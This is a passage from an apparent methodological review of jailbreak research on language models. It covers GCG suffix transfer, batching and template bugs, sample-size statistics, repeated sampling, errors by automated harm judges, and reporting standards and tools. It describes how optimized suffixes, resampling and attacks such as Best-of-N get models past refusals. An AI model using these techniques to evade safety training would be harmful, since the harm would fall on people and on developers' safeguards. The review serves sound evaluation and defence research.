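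Storing the weights in 32 bits doubles the memory they need, so Du and colleagues tried recomputing only the model's last layer in FP32, and only when the top two tokens had close scores. On one type of graphics card, this raised the share of identical replies by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more, which limits its use in attack studies, where batching is an obvious way to process hundreds of requests.

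Batching can also cause errors much larger than rounding error. *AdversariaLLM* reports such errors in Hugging Face's standard generation function when requests differ in length and the software pads the shorter ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, that function's batched output matched the single-request reply for 256 tokens 19% of the time, compared with 71% for AdversariaLLM's own function.

Those percentages don't fit the more detailed results in the paper's appendix, where the matching stretch averages 7.5 tokens for the standard function and 52.9 for the new one. If 71% of replies had matched for all 256 tokens, the average would be at least 182. The new function clearly did better on this model, but by how much is uncertain. It also did better on four of the other five models tested and slightly worse on Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft.

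The most worrying case is Zephyr-7B-R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. With the standard function, its batched replies matched its single-request replies for an average of 0.45 tokens, so they usually differed at the first token. The opening of a reply often determines whether the model refuses, so the measured strength of this defence could depend on whether the researcher ran requests in a batch or one at a time.

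When a template inserts the current date, a suffix saved in March will be part of a slightly different input in April, even if the researcher's code hasn't changed. Storing the full sequence of token IDs with each result, as *AdversariaLLM* does, lets researchers detect this change later.

Rounding differences should make some borderline attacks succeed and others fail, so they mostly add noise to an average, but they can still mislead. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a mistake in its own test of an attack that was supposed to get 100 attempts at each request. The code produced the same prompt every time, and the target used greedy decoding, so the attempts differed only through batching noise. The problem was not visible in the stored replies. The researchers found it by counting the distinct prompts and finding one per request. The resulting figure was a valid success rate for a single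 attempt, but it probably understated what 100 different attempts would achieve.

### Errors that inflate success and errors that reduce it

A missing space token reduces success because it hampers the search. Fang and colleagues likewise found that small mismatches in prompts, control flow and retries usually weakened their rebuilt attacks. ISA was the only one of their six difficult attacks that did not improve after repairs, and they suspect the format of system messages and the default limit on reply length. Small mismatches could plausibly weaken an attack with many parts that have to work together, but Fang and colleagues repaired only attacks that had scored too low.

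Wolf and colleagues found errors in the OLMo code they had taken from AdvTok's developers, which apparently raised the attack's success rate. The code left a newline out of the chat template during the search and omitted the marker that opens the assistant's turn when generating replies. Without that marker, the model may treat the request as text to continue instead of a message to answer or refuse. The first version of their paper gave AdvTok a success rate of 56.5% on the original OLMo-2-7B, which fell to 40.0% after the correction. The corrected search also starts from a different tokenization, so the template errors may not account for the whole 16.5-point drop. Other published results from the uncorrected code on OLMo models may also be inflated.

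Some bugs don't consistently raise or lower the measured success rate. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports a fault in how an evaluation resumed from saved progress, which affected 240 replies and 320 scores. Fixing it changed the results for five of 15 combinations of attack and judge, including GCG with Qwen3 as the judge, and left the other ten unchanged. The fault had little effect mainly because most of the misplaced records belonged to harmless requests, which the success rate excludes.

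Errors that favour a paper's main claim are the most likely to survive until publication. A team that proposes an attack will look for a bug if its own method fails, but may not look as carefully if the method does well or a rival method does badly. A team that proposes a defence has the opposite incentive, because a broken attack makes its model look safe. When such an error is published, a later team with correct code will appear to have failed to reproduce the result.

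## How sample size, decoding and judges distort reported success rates

Even when the code is correct, the reported success rate depends on how successes are counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG for 250 steps on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the replies of three open models with keyword matching, a classifier and a rubric. Keyword matching uses the refusal-phrase rule from the original GCG work. The classifier is a model trained on people's preferences between answers. The rubric, taken from the StrongREJECT benchmark and applied by Qwen3-30B, covers whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Each cell gives the success rate in percent for the request alone and then with the suffix.

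| Target | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 → 34 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30 → 90 | 4 → 36 | 24 → 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 74 | 0 → 24 | 0 → 28 |

On Vicuna, the suffix raised the attack success rate by 60 points when responses were scored by keywords, but by only 10 when they were scored by the rubric. Subtracting the baseline, as in ΔASR, therefore doesn't make results from different judges comparable.

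### What 25 requests can show

Many published gaps are much smaller than these and could be due to chance. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows how far chance could move a result. The 95% interval contains every true success rate for which results at least as high as the observed one and results at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%.

For 0 successes in 25 requests, only the upper end needs calculating. It is the rate $p$ at which 25 failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

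$$(1-p)^{25} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.137$$

A suffix that failed on all 25 requests might therefore still work on about one request in seven. The table compares exact intervals with the usual approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors.

| Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Usual approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 150 | 50% | 41.7% to 58.3% | 42.0% to 58.0% |
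| 1 of 25 | 4% | 0.1% to 20.4% | −3.7% to 11.7% |
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% to 13.7% | 0% to 0% |

The normal approximation for confidence intervals works well enough for 75 successes out of 150, an example from *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. For 1 out of 25, however, the interval includes negative success rates, which are impossible, and for 0 out of 25 it has zero width, which falsely implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and many attack papers test 50 or 100 requests.

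### Why three suffixes are not 75 trials

Meade and colleagues tested three suffixes per surrogate on the same 25 requests, so the 75 results for each surrogate are not independent. All three suffixes will probably work on an easy request, and a suffix from a search that went badly will probably fail on most requests.

When every result is a failure, the upper limit on the success rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Zero successes in 75 independent trials would put the limit at 4.8%. If each search counts as one trial, three failed searches are compatible with up to 71% of searches producing a working suffix.

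The uncertainty in an average success rate is also large when the runs disagree. The three suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 50% on the training requests, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so the standard error of the average is 30/√3, or about 17 points. If the 75 results behind that average were independent trials, the standard error would be under 6 points. They carry about as much information as eight independent trials.

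Suppose the team could collect four times as many results. Testing the same three suffixes on 100 requests would barely reduce the standard error, from 17.3 points to about 16.8, because nearly all the variation is between suffixes. Testing 12 suffixes on the original 25 requests would halve the error to 8.7 points. But each extra suffix requires a whole new search, while an extra request requires only one more reply per suffix, which is probably why papers use more requests than seeds. The BOSS variant that scored 40.8 ± 30.9% on Qwen2, for example, had 200 test requests and only three seeds. On Vicuna-7B, where most searches succeed, adding requests is the better choice.

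*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for groups of related results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that these come out too small when there are few groups, so they don't solve the problem of having only three suffixes. Requests also form groups, because a model that refuses one of AdvBench's 25 bomb requests will probably refuse most of the others. Those 25 requests therefore provide less information than 25 unrelated ones would.

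### One reply or many

Most attack studies decode greedily, but chat services usually sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Greedy decoding can miss harmful replies that a user would see after a few attempts. It can also overstate the success of a suffix whose greedy reply is harmful but whose sampled replies mostly aren't.

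Sampling also allows repeated attempts at the same request. If a model always answers 20% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, the success rate is 20% whether it gives one reply per request or 49. If it instead has a 20% chance of answering any request on each attempt, one reply per request still gives 20% on average, but with 49 replies almost every request succeeds at least once.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in Llama-2's 7B and 13B chat models. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. When one success among 49 replies was enough, the rate rose with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success per reply to a small chance.

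They use this to criticize a published comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat, in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time and GCG 31%. GCG got one reply per request, from its final suffix. Generation Exploitation got 392, eight from each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, its chance of at least one success in 392 independent replies is

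$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

The 58-point gap therefore can't show which attack is better. A fairer test would give GCG 392 attempts too, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

Repeated sampling can produce successful attacks without a suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The 83% therefore overstates how unsafe the model is, but it is still the baseline for judging a jailbreak that gets 50 tries.

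Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sampled one reply per request from Llama-2-7B, none of their 50 unaltered requests succeeded. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% when judged by keywords and 50% when judged by the rubric. Some replies were incoherent or off topic, which helps explain the gap.

Attackers can combine sampling with optimization. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, report that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37%. The many-trial success rate, which counts an attack as successful if any of many replies succeeds, suits an attacker who can retry freely. The single-trial rate, which counts only one reply to one finished prompt, matters more against a provider that blocks users who send hundreds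 of similar messages.

The point at which a reply is cut off also affects how many attacks are counted as successful. A short limit may cut off a reply that starts with "Sure" before it turns into a refusal, or a harmful answer before the harmful part. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* finds no consistent standard and favours judging the whole reply, because that is what a user would read. But judges can misclassify long replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) added harmless text of increasing length to the end of harmful replies, and the share that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12% to 94%.

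### How small judging errors add up

Many-trial tests give the judge more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to turn a failed request into a success. If a judge wrongly counts a harmless reply 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, 250 harmless replies produce at least one false success with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 0.92$$

| False-positive rate per reply | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 250 tries |
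|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

In practice, a judge's errors are correlated. Neighbouring steps of a GCG search use nearly the same suffix and often get nearly the same reply, so a judge that is right about one is usually right about the next. The true inflation therefore lies between the values in the first and last columns.

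Judge errors matter for the six versions of GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had 250 tries per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 400, and its errors were independent, those errors alone could have produced the lowest success rate, 47%. That is unlikely, but only a person reading the flagged replies could rule it out.

A language model judge that samples its verdicts may also call the same reply harmful once and safe the next time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested this with four attacks that need no gradients, and counted a success only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful". The success rate of one attack, Crescendo, was 86% with the judge's temperature at 0 and 32% at 1. The test had only ten prompts, and the ten-verdict rule is severe. A reply that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature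 to 0 removes this source of variation, but the judge can still be consistently wrong.

### From refusal phrases to model judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Yujie Mu, 2026) traces how the methods for judging jailbreaks have changed. Early studies searched replies for refusal phrases, which takes little computation and is repeatable. Others used moderation classifiers, which detect harmful language and can miss a harmful answer in neutral words. HarmBench then trained a classifier to decide whether a reply carries out a specific harmful behaviour. Later methods prompt a general language model for a verdict, give it a rubric, or, in the case of JADES, split the request into smaller questions and score the answer to each.

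The older methods are still in use. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing models with attacks. Of these, 39 used classifiers, 35 used model judges, 14 used refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, with some papers using several. Twenty-three did not define harmfulness.

The researchers then applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from GCG attacks on two Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled every reply and found 48 successes. The table lists five of the judges, with their success rates in percent and the number of errors each made relative to the researcher's labels.

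| Judge | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8 |

Llama-2 looks more vulnerable than Llama-3 when the HarmBench classifier judges the replies, but less vulnerable when OpenAI Moderation does. The annotator found little difference between the two models. OpenAI Moderation read only the replies, not the requests, and flagged 32 Llama-3 refusals, mostly refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed many harmful replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews.

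The success rates are low partly because each search tried only 6,400 candidates, 2.5% of the number in the original recipe. A single annotator's labels are also open to dispute. For example, Wan and colleagues counted a fake news story as a success only if it was plausibly harmful, while another team might count any story that the model agreed to write.

The reported success rate also depends on the score at which a reply counts as a success. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

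*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compares two popular judges on a much larger scale. The team ran ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench requests and scored the 5,269,564 replies with both HarmBench's classifier and a small model trained for StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT judge consistently reported lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models, which makes it harder to correct for than a constant gap. Even four models built from the same Mistral-7B base had clearly different gaps.

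All these tests tried each request many times, so a single disputed reply could change the result for a whole request. The judges probably agreed on individual replies much more often than those percentages suggest. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate for a given attack.

### A human audit of the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) provides human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were plain requests with repeated sampling, GCG, a GCG variant that uses a judge's feedback during the search, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request's spelling and tries up to 10,000 times. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 replies themselves and hired annotators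 for the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, the two groups agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

The labelled replies were not a random sample because, to save effort, the team labelled only those that had already been rated harmful by the StrongREJECT judge. People judged 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reports these shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts give the reverse, and the paper's remark that higher scores were rarer supports the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four out of five of the judge's "successes" in this sample were false positives.

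The team then drew a balanced set of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless, and tested four other judges on it. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier scored 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

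Much of the apparent conflict between these figures and Yujie Mu's results probably comes from which replies the researchers chose. In Mu's results, JADES agreed with human labels 92% and 95% of the time on two sets of replies, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%, and HarmBench's classifier reached 88% on the first set. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are clear refusals that every judge recognizes. One judge flags the other 100, and half of those are truly harmful. A second judge that guessed at random on the 100 would be right about half the time on them and still be about 95% accurate overall. The audit tested only replies that one judge had flagged, so "coin flip" describes accuracy on those hard cases rather than on all replies.

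Those cases matter most for attack research because they decide the success rate. The audit corrects each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also found harmful. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The paper shows the corrected rates only in a chart. For illustration, with a precision of 22%, the average implied by the counts, a reported success rate of 80% would become about 17%.

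That correction is too harsh when a request has several flagged replies. If each has an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful, five of them give a 71% chance that at least one is. The audit finds that confidence rises with the number of flagged replies, and it recommends collecting several instead of stopping at the first. The audit can't count harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled them.

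Eiras and colleagues show that a judge can miss many more harmful replies when their style changes. They took 100 replies with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. A new round of human labels matched the old ones almost perfectly. When the replies read like stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones (36%), up from 6 (12%). Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. An attack that makes a model answer in story form could therefore look weaker than it is under one judge but not another.

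### When an imperfect judge can still rank attacks

Researchers can still learn from flawed judges if the effect is large enough, as *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* acknowledges in its discussion of opposing views. How large depends on the errors. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. For single-trial tests, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

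$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) turns this round to estimate the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated judges was checked against 600 human-labelled replies. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These errors inflate low success rates and deflate high ones, so a reported 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.6%, and a reported 40% to about 51%.

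A judge with the same TPR and FPR on two attacks would still rank them correctly on average, because the expected gap between their measured success rates is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.74.

A judge can distort a comparison when its error rates differ between the attacks or models being compared. Suppose two models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on one model but 90% and 30% on the other, the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Something similar seems to have happened in a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 StrongREJECT prompts. The automated judge rated o1 safe on about 88% of prompts and Claude on about 79%, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human labelers rated them safe on 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be chance (p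 ≈ 0.38).

A small human check can show whether a gap is safe from this. Suppose it finds that the judge's FPR is at most $f$ and its miss rate at most $m$ for both attacks. Attack A is then truly better than attack B whenever

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_A - f}{1-f} > \frac{\text{ASR}_B}{1-m}$$

Suppose a judge counts at most 10% of failed attacks as successes ($f$) and misses at most 25% of successful ones ($m$). Reported rates of 80% for attack A and 40% for attack B are then far enough apart to show that A is better, because A's true rate is at least 78% and B's is at most 53%. Reported rates of 60% and 50% are not, because B's true rate could be as high as 67%. These limits don't include sampling error, and when an attack gets many tries at each request, $f$ and $m$ have to be measured per request instead of per reply.

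Some comparisons hold even when the judge changes. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight judges, removing the refusal direction scored at least 58 points higher than GCG under every judge. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks through images, found that replacing the automated judge with a person's labels changed the estimated success rates by up to seven points but didn't reverse any of the main comparisons.

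The 28-point effect of Llama-2's missing space token is also fairly reliable, because both versions of the attack used the same model, requests, judge and number of tries. A gap of the same size between GCG and Best-of-N would be much less reliable, because the two attacks produce different kinds of replies and give the judge very different numbers of chances to make a mistake.

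## Reporting standards and shared tools and what each would fix

Many disputes about white-box attacks would be easier to settle if researchers recorded more of what they did. For example, Yang and colleagues' results for plain GCG on Vicuna differ from Xiao and colleagues' by 55 points. An instruction in the prompt may account for much of this gap, but confirming that would require the exact inputs from both teams.

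The table lists eight standards and the failure each one addresses. A standard is "proposed" if researchers have recommended it, "in use" if at least one study or tool follows it, and "enforced" if a tool or leaderboard rejects results that don't meet it. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, including one for jailbreaks.

| Standard | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
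| Report every surrogate tried, including failures | A lucky surrogate looks typical | In use by Meade and colleagues |
| Give the full surrogate-by-target table, with no-suffix rates | Averages hide one-way transfer, and permissive targets look vulnerable | In use by Meade and colleagues; MLCommons also measures baselines |
| State the number of seeds and the rule for choosing the reported suffix | The best run looks like an average one | In use; enforced for seeds on Ben-Tov and Sharif's leaderboard |
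| Give baselines equal compute and equal tuning | A new method beats a neglected old one | Compute: enforced on the same leaderboard. Tuning: proposed by Panfilov and colleagues |
| Store attacks as text and as token IDs | A suffix works only in the researcher's own program | In use in AdversariaLLM |
| Record the exact template, system message, precision and model version | Two teams test different inputs under one name | Proposed by Beyer and colleagues; AdversariaLLM enforces a choice of precision |
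| Use two judges and check a sample by hand | A judge's errors favour one attack or model | Proposed by Beyer and colleagues |
| Report intervals | Chance differences look real | Proposed by Beyer and colleagues; in use in some papers |

The enforced standards apply only inside one tool or leaderboard, and researchers can publish without using either.

### What to report about the searches

Suppose each search has a 20% chance of producing a suffix that transfers to a particular target. A team that runs five searches has a 67% chance of finding at least one such suffix ($1 - 0.8^5$). If the team publishes only that suffix, a second team that runs one new search has an 80% chance of failing, even if neither team has made a mistake. If the first team reported the results of all five searches, the second team could roughly estimate how often a new search would succeed.

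The rule for choosing the final suffix can affect the reported success rate. A team might choose the suffix with the lowest loss, the one that did best on separate requests to the surrogate, or the one that did best on the target. An attacker who can query the target may well use the last rule, but those queries are then part of the attack. The final success rate should be measured on requests that were not used to choose the suffix, because its success on the selection requests will be partly luck.

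A no-suffix baseline should remove only the optimized string and keep any instruction in the template. Ben-Tov and Sharif include two controls of this kind in their comparison of jailbreak techniques. One adds twenty exclamation marks to the request, and the other puts the same marks inside a handwritten jailbreak template. The second measures how much the template achieves without a search.

### What to report about inputs and judgements

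Another team can send the text to any model, and the token IDs show what the search tested. Converting the text back to IDs and comparing the two lists exposes suffixes that no user could type. Beyer and colleagues go further and recommend that attack code keep the whole attack as a string throughout the search, in a form that a user could paste into a chat.

For an open model, the reported version should include the revision of the weights, tokenizer and template files, because a developer can correct a template without renaming the model. For a commercial model, it should include the dated version name, the interface and the test dates.

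Beyer and colleagues suggest scoring replies with at least two popular judges, such as those from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. A second judge adds little compute compared with the attack's search. The hand check is more valuable than the second judge, because automated judges tend to make the same mistakes.

An interval is useful only if readers know what it covers. In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions. Suffix attacks also raise the question of how well another search with the same settings would do. An interval based on 500 replies to one suffix doesn't cover that, however narrow it is.

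### A model report

The following report describes an invented experiment with four open models, called A, B, C and D.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do universal GCG suffixes from A, B or C work on D? |
| Surrogates tried | A, B and C; no others started |
| Targets | A, B, C and D, with revision identifiers for weights, tokenizer and template |
| Requests | 25 for the search, 25 for choosing a suffix, 100 for the test; no overlap |
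| Search | GCG, 20 tokens, 500 steps, 512 candidates per step, k = 256 |
| Seeds | 1 to 5 for each surrogate, so 15 searches |
| Selection rule | Highest success on the surrogate over the 25 selection requests; fixed before the test |
| Compute | At most 7.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs per search and 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> in all, failures included |
| Tuning | None; original settings, no rival method |
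| Input | Developer's template, no system message, fixed date; full text and token IDs stored |
| Precision | BF16, one type of graphics card, one request at a time |
| Replies | One per request, greedy decoding, no cut-off |
| Judges | HarmBench's classifier for the main results, StrongREJECT's as a second judge |
| Hand check | 50 flagged and 50 unflagged replies from D to A's suffixes |
| Intervals | 95%, across the five suffixes from each surrogate |

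The results table gives the average success rate of the five suffixes in percent, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Direct attacks are in bold.

| Surrogate | On A | On B | On C | On D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 2 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| A | **61 (22–84)** | 58 (41–70) | 3 (0–9) | 19 (7–38) |
| B | 4 (1–8) | **88 (81–93)** | 0 (0–1) | 9 (5–14) |
| C | 5 (0–21) | 37 (22–71) | **8 (0–38)** | 11 (4–29) |

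Suffixes transfer from A to B but hardly from B to A. Four of the five searches on C failed, so a paper that reported only the fifth would make C look like a usable surrogate.

For transfer from A to D, the five suffixes succeeded on 7%, 12%, 16%, 22% and 38% of requests, an average of 19%. The standard deviation is 12.0 points, so the standard error of the average is 12.0/√5, or 5.3 points. With five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from 4% to 34%. Subtracting the 6% baseline leaves an average gain of 13 points, with an interval from −2 to 28. At least one suffix clearly works on D, but five searches are too few to show that a typical suffix does. The average gain from A to B is 34 points, with an interval from 20 to 48, so transfer from A to B is well established for these 100 requests.

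The suffix chosen by the selection rule scored 22% on D. The target for a replication is 22% if it uses the same rule and 19% if it averages over seeds. The 38% is worth reporting as the best of five.

In the hand check, people agreed with the main judge on 41 of the 50 flagged replies and found 2 harmful replies among the 50 it had passed. The judge flagged 95 of the 500 replies from D, and at the same rate of agreement, about 78 of those should be harmful. It passed the other 405, and if 4% of those are harmful, it missed about 16. The corrected rate is then (78 + 16)/500, or about 19%, the same as the uncorrected rate. Checking only the flagged replies would have given about 16%.

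Finding 2 misses in a sample of only 50 unflagged replies is compatible with a true share from 0.5% to 13.7%. Even if the share of correct flags were known exactly, the corrected success rate could therefore be between 16% and 27%. The team would learn more from reading another 100 unflagged replies than from adding a third automated judge.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Shared tools can supply much of such a report automatically. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, were the first widely used attempts to do this for jailbreaks. HarmBench combines a set of harmful requests with a trained classifier and code for many attacks. JailbreakBench offers 100 harmful requests and an archive of attack prompts, so later researchers can test the same strings instead of rebuilding them.

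Their requests and judges are still in regular use. Several of the 2025 and 2026 experiments on surrogates and search settings use HarmBench's requests and classifier, and AdversariaLLM includes both sets of requests.

The attack software is more dated. In AdversariaLLM's comparison of frameworks, HarmBench lacks compute tracking, tests for refusal of harmless requests, and support for sampling many replies. Beyer and colleagues found that its code, like Gray Swan AI's, often accepts attacks that no user could enter. Both benchmarks also rely on GCG, although newer search methods rank higher at equal compute. A team that uses HarmBench's requests and judge therefore still has to specify the search, the template and the compute.

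### AdversariaLLM and JudgeZoo

AdversariaLLM covers more of the experiment. It stores every setting and the token IDs that the model received at each step, including those from the system message and template. It also corrects several models' templates and requires users to choose a number format, because they tend not to notice the default.

It also counts queries, time and FLOPs, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies. Most of the effort in Best-of-N goes into sampling, while most of the effort in GCG goes into finding the prompt, and a single total would hide this difference.

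AdversariaLLM focuses on open models because many of its attacks need gradients. It is designed for models with any defence built in, so it doesn't yet support defences that wrap around the model, such as SmoothLLM. Its records let researchers compare seeds and surrogates properly, but they still have to run enough of both and publish the failures.

AdversariaLLM's companion package, JudgeZoo, provides 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their set-up differs from the published one, for example in the model that does the judging. JudgeZoo can be used on its own, and its developers think judging is the step most likely to become standard, since few researchers have adopted whole attack frameworks. Two teams can use JudgeZoo to apply a judge in the same way, but the judge may still be wrong, so the hand check remains necessary.

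### A leaderboard for search methods

Ben-Tov and Sharif have turned their comparison of 14 search methods into a public leaderboard that accepts new methods. New methods run on the same models, requests and seeds as the original 14, with the same compute limit. Researchers who propose a method no longer have to reimplement the old ones, and can't give the old ones less compute than their own.

The leaderboard ranks methods by loss on the attacked model, although an attacker wants harmful replies rather than low loss. Ranking methods by the harmfulness of the replies gives nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is good evidence that loss separates strong methods from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it correctly orders neighbouring methods near the top, because a few very poor methods can produce a high correlation by themselves. The leaderboard also doesn't measure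 transfer or solve the problem of unequal tuning.

Leaderboards were easier for computer vision researchers, who agreed on a limit to how much an attack could change each pixel. This gave everyone the same definition of a difficult attack. Text attacks have no such limit, because a user can type almost anything. Compute is the nearest substitute, but it measures the attacker's effort, and a handwritten prompt that uses little compute may break a model when a long search fails.

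### Why researchers still write their own code

Despite these tools, researchers still write separate code for many new attacks. Beyer and colleagues attribute this, from their own experience, to inflexible and unreliable frameworks. Some frameworks try to treat all models alike and hide the differences that cause errors, which makes them hard to learn and frustrating to debug. Researchers also can't count on long-term maintenance, so they have little reason to add their method to someone else's framework. Maintaining a framework takes years, and universities and conferences give little credit for it.

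These reasons make sense for each researcher, but when every paper uses its own code and its own subset of requests, later researchers have to rerun the old attacks before they can compare anything. Automated rebuilding of the kind Fang and colleagues tested may reduce this work, though so far only for attacks that don't use gradients.

One advantage of separate code is that implementations can be checked against each other, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did with their version of GCG and Gray Swan AI's. If everyone used the same library, a mistake such as Llama 2's missing space token would affect every result in the same direction, and agreement between papers would no longer be evidence that the results were correct. A reasonable compromise is to share requests, judges and file formats but keep at least two independent implementations of the search.

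### What conferences could require

Beyer and colleagues want conferences to adopt mandatory reproducibility guidelines specific to each subfield, and reviewers to consistently reject papers that don't meet them. They think general guidelines are easy to ignore when parts of them are irrelevant or unrealistic for a particular kind of work. They consider the NeurIPS paper checklist and the ICLR reviewer guide, both from 2023, a start, but want such guidelines to be much more common and prominent.

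Questions specific to the subfield help because few people would mention a space token if asked only whether a paper gives "all experimental details". Asking whether the researchers compared the token IDs of a real reply with those of the target response would catch an error in that token.

Consistent rejection is harder. Fang and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of reproducibility, note that checklists and badges already exist but that peer review is too slow and coarse to catch failures reliably. Even people who care about the problem overlook things, as when Beyer and colleagues call for uncertainty estimates but list the success rates of their six GCG versions without intervals. Reviewers have a few hours per paper and rarely rerun a search that takes days, but they could check that a results table has a no-suffix row, or that a file of token IDs exists and matches the text. Software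 could do some of these checks before a person reads the paper.

### Official guidance

Government guidance published in 2026 covers many of the same practices but mostly does not address jailbreaks. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until the end of March. The guide is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks. NIST expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors.

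In July, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on NIST's draft and explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated tests of refusal. Some of its recommendations would still help attack researchers. It recommends that evaluators check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, score all models by the same criteria, and record each change to a test with its reason and effect. The guide also mentions Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute that comes with many public benchmarks. Shared software like this can standardize how evaluators run a test, but the guide doesn't settle how they should conduct or report a suffix search.

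The network's guide comes closest to citing a legal requirement in a footnote about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and internal and external validity. The code addresses AI developers, so it doesn't directly apply to an academic team that publishes a suffix.

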